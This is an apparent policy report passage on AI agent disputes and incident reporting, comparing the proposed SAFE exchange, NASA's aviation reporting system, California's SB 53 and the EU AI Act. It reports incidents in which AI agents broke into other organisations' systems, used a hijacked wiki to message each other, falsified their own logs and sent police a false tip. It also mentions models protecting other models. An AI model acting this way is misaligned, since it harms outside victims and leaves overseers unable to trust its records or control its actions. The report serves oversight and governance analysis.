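Independent tests of related tasks are less encouraging, though they used models that are now old. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models took the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, and both an official committee and an AI grader marked their answers. The AI grader gave higher marks than the committee throughout and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee found. It gave the best answer 90 points and a much worse one 85. Because agents write well, an arbitrator with this fault would be too easily impressed by their bad arguments.

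AI judges can also contradict themselves. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared several runs of the same models on tasks such as checking summaries for errors. Accuracy varied a good deal between runs for Llama 3.1 but was fairly stable for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. A panel of three arbitrators reduces random mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A panel of three copies of one model would help much less, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

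Some questions may have no reliable answer. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), people and models rated the outcomes of 50 simulated mediations on three measures. When they rated how satisfied the parties were, people's agreement with one another was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with people on this measure ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. Agreement was much higher on whether the parties had reached a consensus and whether they were likely to go to court. Judging what a buyer meant by "Portland" is more like judging satisfaction than either of the other two, so another panel might easily have divided the $250 differently.

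An arbitrator might also favour an agent built on its own developer's models over one built on a rival's. Neither draft includes a test for this. Kotecha recommends publishing bias audits, but the sample audit of an AI arbitrator covers gender, organisation size and claim size. Stone recommends a list of arbitrators with models from several developers, but that isn't enough on its own. If a third of the arbitrators on a long list ran on the same developer's models as the buyer's agent, they would form a majority on about a quarter of random three-member panels.

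The earlier experiments in which models protected other models make this possibility worth taking seriously, though they didn't test arbitrators. One test would be to submit the same case twice, swapping the agents' models, and see whether the ruling changes. A simpler precaution is to exclude both agents' developers from the panel. The arbitration service would then need to know which models the agents run on, but an A2A agent card has no field for that.

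### Whether a court would enforce the result

The US Federal Arbitration Act generally makes a written agreement to arbitrate binding, and Stone designed the arbitration mandate to count as one. The principal signs the mandate in person before the agent starts work. Legally, this is the best part of the design, because it is harder for a company to deny its own signature than a clause its agent accepted during a purchase.

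Stone nevertheless forbids anyone from presenting the protocol as a guarantee that a court will enforce arbitration. Enforcement depends partly on whether both sides validly agreed to arbitrate and on which law applies. The deal itself may also be in doubt, because an operator that is hacked or misled by a language model may produce an order the principal never intended. Stone lists this risk as unsolved for the two lower tiers. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the rules for contracts formed between two agents are unsettled and vary by country. It also quotes Anthropic telling investors it is unclear when an agent's actions could "create binding legal obligations" for the company using it.

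Escrow makes these doubts less important in practice. Once the arbitrators have ruled, the money moves without a court's help, and the loser has to decide whether to sue. Few would sue over $175, but the loser of a larger case would have some arguments. American courts can set aside an award if an arbitrator was evidently partial or refused to hear important evidence, and the loser could cite the SwarmSync list and the four-hour deadline to support these complaints. The loser could also argue that a ruling by software is not an arbitration award.

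### Checking the contract before the agent acts

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture to prevent many of these disputes. The architecture would put every agent on a public register that links it to a person or company legally responsible for it. The agent's instructions, and its company's contracts with other companies, would be written both in ordinary language and as rules that software can apply. A separate program, the legal interlock, would check each significant action against those rules before the agent took it. The interlock could allow the action, block it, refer it to a person, or pass it to another system that the contract names.

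If a rule had required every hotel booking to name a state, the interlock could have stopped the agent before any money moved and prompted the business to specify which Portland it meant. For the parts order, the factory and the supplier would load the same definition of "delivery" into their interlocks. An AI component could make the check stricter but never approve something the rules had blocked.

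The approach works only if somebody thinks of the rule in advance, and a person who foresaw the confusion could have just written "Oregon". Referring every doubtful case to a person would also produce many questions, and the paper says it has not solved how to present them at the speed agents work. The software rule decides what the agent may do even where it differs from the ordinary wording, but the wording normally prevails in a later dispute. An agent could therefore get approval for an action that a court later finds to be a breach.

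The architecture would not replace an arbitrator. The main contract between two companies must include a dispute procedure of their choice and some form of recourse, such as escrow or insurance. They could choose Stone's procedure, although the paper's principles count against the way Stone has set it up. The paper argues that AI companies should not own or run the legal infrastructure that governs them, because nobody should judge their own case. It has a similar problem, since it leaves open whose system should decide a case that two companies' interlocks refer onward, a choice it compares to picking a court.

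No results yet show whether the architecture reduces harm. A simulation is under way at a supercomputing centre in Australia, and the paper describes its claims about preventing failures as design claims that still need formal proof. According to the paper, the benefit is likely to depend on how many companies register their agents. A company can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but that won't stop an agent that breaks in.

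## A shared incident exchange and the reporting laws

A company may not notice that somebody else's agent has broken into its systems. The logs kept by the agent's operator often show what happened, but somebody has to read them and then contact the company. In 2026 this sometimes took months.

### How long victims waited

| Incident | When it happened | Who found out late | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
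| OpenAI's agents take over a dormant German wiki and use it to exchange messages | May | The public, in September | About four months |
| An OpenAI agent breaches a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | The Australian government, in September | About three months |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders | July | The police | About two months |

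Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Reuters connected OpenAI to the wiki in September. The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the Philadelphia dates come from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The last two cases seem to have done little direct damage. The tip ended up marked as spam, and Australia's prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" but its effects minor. Other incidents may do more harm. If an agent had altered medical records, doctors might have relied on them for three months.

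Each delay includes the time the operator took to notice what its agent had done and the time it then took to tell anyone. The Philadelphia police objected to both, but most reporting rules limit only the time between noticing and telling.

### What the exchange would require

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a week-old group of more than 120 companies and other organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The exchange would collect confidential reports of security incidents involving AI, look for recurring failures, and publish advice on preventing them. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the first draft. Hugging Face had fought off OpenAI's agents three weeks before the proposal.

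According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. An event would be reportable even if the agent mistook a real system for a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

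Members would also have to preserve the agent's prompts, step-by-step traces and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the harness, the software around the model, serves as the agent's flight recorder. OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify their own logs, so the harness can serve this purpose only if the agent cannot tamper with whatever writes the record.

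The 72-hour limit in the table comes from Cybersecurity Dive and the others from Axios.

| Time limit | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
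| 90 days | Gives an update on its fixes |

These limits would have changed little about the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of recognising that the agents were its own. Only its technical report would have missed the deadline, by a week. The rule on near misses might have mattered more. If the draft's definition covers the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, a report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the attack. That report could have helped only if SAFE's analysts had seen its significance.

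Members publish the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". This is a large exception, because a company that expects a lawsuit can nearly always cite a legal constraint.

### Who has joined

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments. There is no sign of a final version since then.

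OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the alliance, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. Google is not a member either, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists some other model makers as members, including SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Perplexity and Amazon, which were in litigation with each other at the time, both joined on the day of the proposal.

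Many of the members sell security products or run services that agents might attack. Without the leading developers, the exchange would mostly receive evidence from victims. It could tell Hugging Face that other companies had seen similar attacks, but often not whose agents were responsible.

The alliance also promotes open models, which may put off companies whose best models are closed. The Linux Foundation responds that SAFE should operate neutrally and treat open and proprietary systems alike. Separating the exchange from the alliance would easily show whether the promotion of open models is the real obstacle.

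Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already signed an agreement to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement covers flaws that could compromise AI safety, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. None of the three categories is meant for cases where a developer's own agent harms an outside party.

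*OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also published its own framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI behaviour its developers did not intend, along with six more incidents. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for such disclosures. SAFE could become that standard if OpenAI joined.

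### The aviation system behind SAFE

SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for fifty years. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

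The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about such near misses. But pilots are unlikely to report their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA therefore funds the system, while NASA, which cannot punish pilots, receives and analyses the reports.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. Each report form includes a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Its analysts then delete everything else that could identify the people or companies involved. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA promptly sends the anonymous version to the FAA and others who can act.

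The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. It may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a radar record, and find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years, and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes, or events that reveal a pilot to be unqualified. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached.

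By April 2026, NASA's aviation reporting system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. An exchange that collected only the worst AI incidents would miss most of the reports that could lead to such alerts. NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The evidence that it works consists mainly of changes it contributed to, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

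### Protections that SAFE leaves out

| | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, such as a pilot or mechanic | Mainly member organisations |
| Who holds the reports | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | A neutral exchange that nobody has set up yet |
| Names | NASA deletes them | The first report is confidential, but the member may have to publish its own account within 30 days |
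| Use of the report against the reporter | The FAA may not use it | No protection |
| Penalties for the mistake | The FAA waives them for prompt reports of honest mistakes | No waiver |

A pilot has a selfish reason to report, because the receipt from NASA helps if the FAA investigates later. A company that reports to SAFE gains some goodwill but takes on a legal risk, because a regulator or an injured party could ask a court for the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that developers are reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure, and suggests a safe harbor, which is legal protection for parties that report their own mistakes. California's suit has probably strengthened that reluctance, because it made public an incident count that OpenAI itself had supplied.

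The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing information will be enough. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that "there's been very little pushback". But security teams mostly share information about outsiders who attacked them, while SAFE would ask a company to report what its own agent did to someone else. Two of the companies most likely to have to do so have not joined.

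Deleting names from reports would also hide identities less well than it does in aviation. NASA receives about 10,000 reports a month from a very large workforce. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a report on 1,200 agents running on an unreleased model would identify the developer to anyone in the industry. This makes legal protection more important for AI developers.

The aviation rules would not have protected OpenAI over the break-in, because they exclude accidents and its agents had done real damage to another company. They would have protected an early report about the message board. This boundary is sensible because victims need to know who harmed them even if the operator doesn't want to admit it, while outsiders rarely learn of a near miss unless someone volunteers it.

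A safe harbor of this kind also need not limit an injured party's right to sue. The FAA waives its own penalties but cannot waive a passenger's claim for damages. If a regulator had made the same promise to AI developers, Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. The promise would matter less to a developer that feared private lawsuits more than fines, which is a good reason to test it before relying on it.

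Aviation's other advantage is that individuals, such as an airline's mechanics, can report to NASA without their employer's permission. Under SAFE, an engineer who noticed agents misbehaving would normally depend on their employer to send the report, and the employer might not want to.

### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

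The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
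- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to produce this behaviour don't count.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was clearly right about the first three kinds, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

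The fourth kind is more debatable. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to produce deception. The state could reasonably conclude that the deception did not raise the risk of a catastrophe. But the law's list of catastrophic risks includes models that evade their developer's control and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what hundreds of agents did in July.

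State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 at the time, but since the break-in they have called for SB 53 to be made stricter.

A lower threshold alone would not have helped Hugging Face, because SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state but not the victim. The state may share reports with the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for warning a foreign government such as Australia's. The public can't request the reports and will get only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

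### What OpenAI had to tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that developers can sign sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and, according to the law firm BCLP, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

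ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day deadline also applies when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. This rule is useful when an agent attacks another system, because the developer can't delay its report until it has proof. If the developer reports its suspicion and the victim reports the attack, the authority can connect the two reports.

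OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in and filed a report about the German wiki. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, would not say when the wiki report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly or only after journalists found the story.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The unit responsible had a small staff for investigating several of the world's richest companies at once. It had 36 people when the powers took effect, The Next Web reported.

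The Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether that assurance will hold in practice. It is also weaker than the aviation rule, since the Commission has not promised to ignore the report when it decides on a fine.

California's deadline and the EU code's two-day deadline both start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time. The FAA avoids this problem by starting its ten-day deadline when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of the violation. The same wording in an AI law would give developers a reason to check their logs. Under that wording, Anthropic would have had to explain why it did not notice the false tip in July in the Philadelphia case.

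### Changes that GovAI recommends

The research organisation GovAI published a critique of the state and EU rules on 18 September. It observes that the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and their victims, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers:

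- require reports of near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of the most serious cases
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source
- specify which data developers must keep
- try out safe harbors for candid, early reports
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

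SAFE's draft already includes near misses, a list of evidence to keep, updates on fixes and shared lessons. Its members could start on these without waiting for a new law. But only a government can waive its own penalties or oblige OpenAI and Anthropic to take part.

Independent investigation also needs legal backing. METR investigated OpenAI by invitation and on agreed terms. An investigator with a legal right to the records could have asked what OpenAI's managers knew in May. The EU does not require an independent investigation even after a serious incident.

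The recommendation on near misses is harder to assess. Pilots report near misses voluntarily. If a law made AI developers report every one, they might define the term narrowly or stop looking for cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study published by the research organisation RAND, examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A law could combine the two by requiring reports of actual harm and protecting companies that voluntarily report near misses.

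Protection from penalties appeals to a company only if it has penalties to fear. The FAA's waiver matters to pilots because the FAA suspends licences. California can offer developers very little, since its largest penalty is $1 million and the most serious agent attack of the year fell below its threshold. The EU is better placed to test a safe harbor, because a promise not to fine a developer 3% of its turnover would be worth much more.

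### After the report

Neither SAFE nor these reporting rules would decide who was at fault or compensate the victim. This is deliberate for SAFE, which the Linux Foundation describes as a place for shared learning "rather than focusing on blame or enforcement".

A prompt notice still makes compensation easier to get, because the victim learns whom to claim against and the duty to preserve evidence should mean that the agent's logs still exist when a court asks for them. The report can be kept confidential without hiding the facts. The FAA's rule, for example, protects what the pilot told NASA but lets the FAA act on evidence from any other source. An AI law could similarly protect the report to the exchange while leaving the original logs open to a court.

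The exchange would have little power over a member that reported late. It could presumably expel the member, but that would do less harm than being cut off by a card network or losing access to a large store. The victim would also have to pursue any claim outside the exchange. If Australia wanted OpenAI to pay for checking and repairing the Medicare portal, it would have to negotiate with the company or sue it. SAFE's deadlines would only have allowed it to start in June instead of September.
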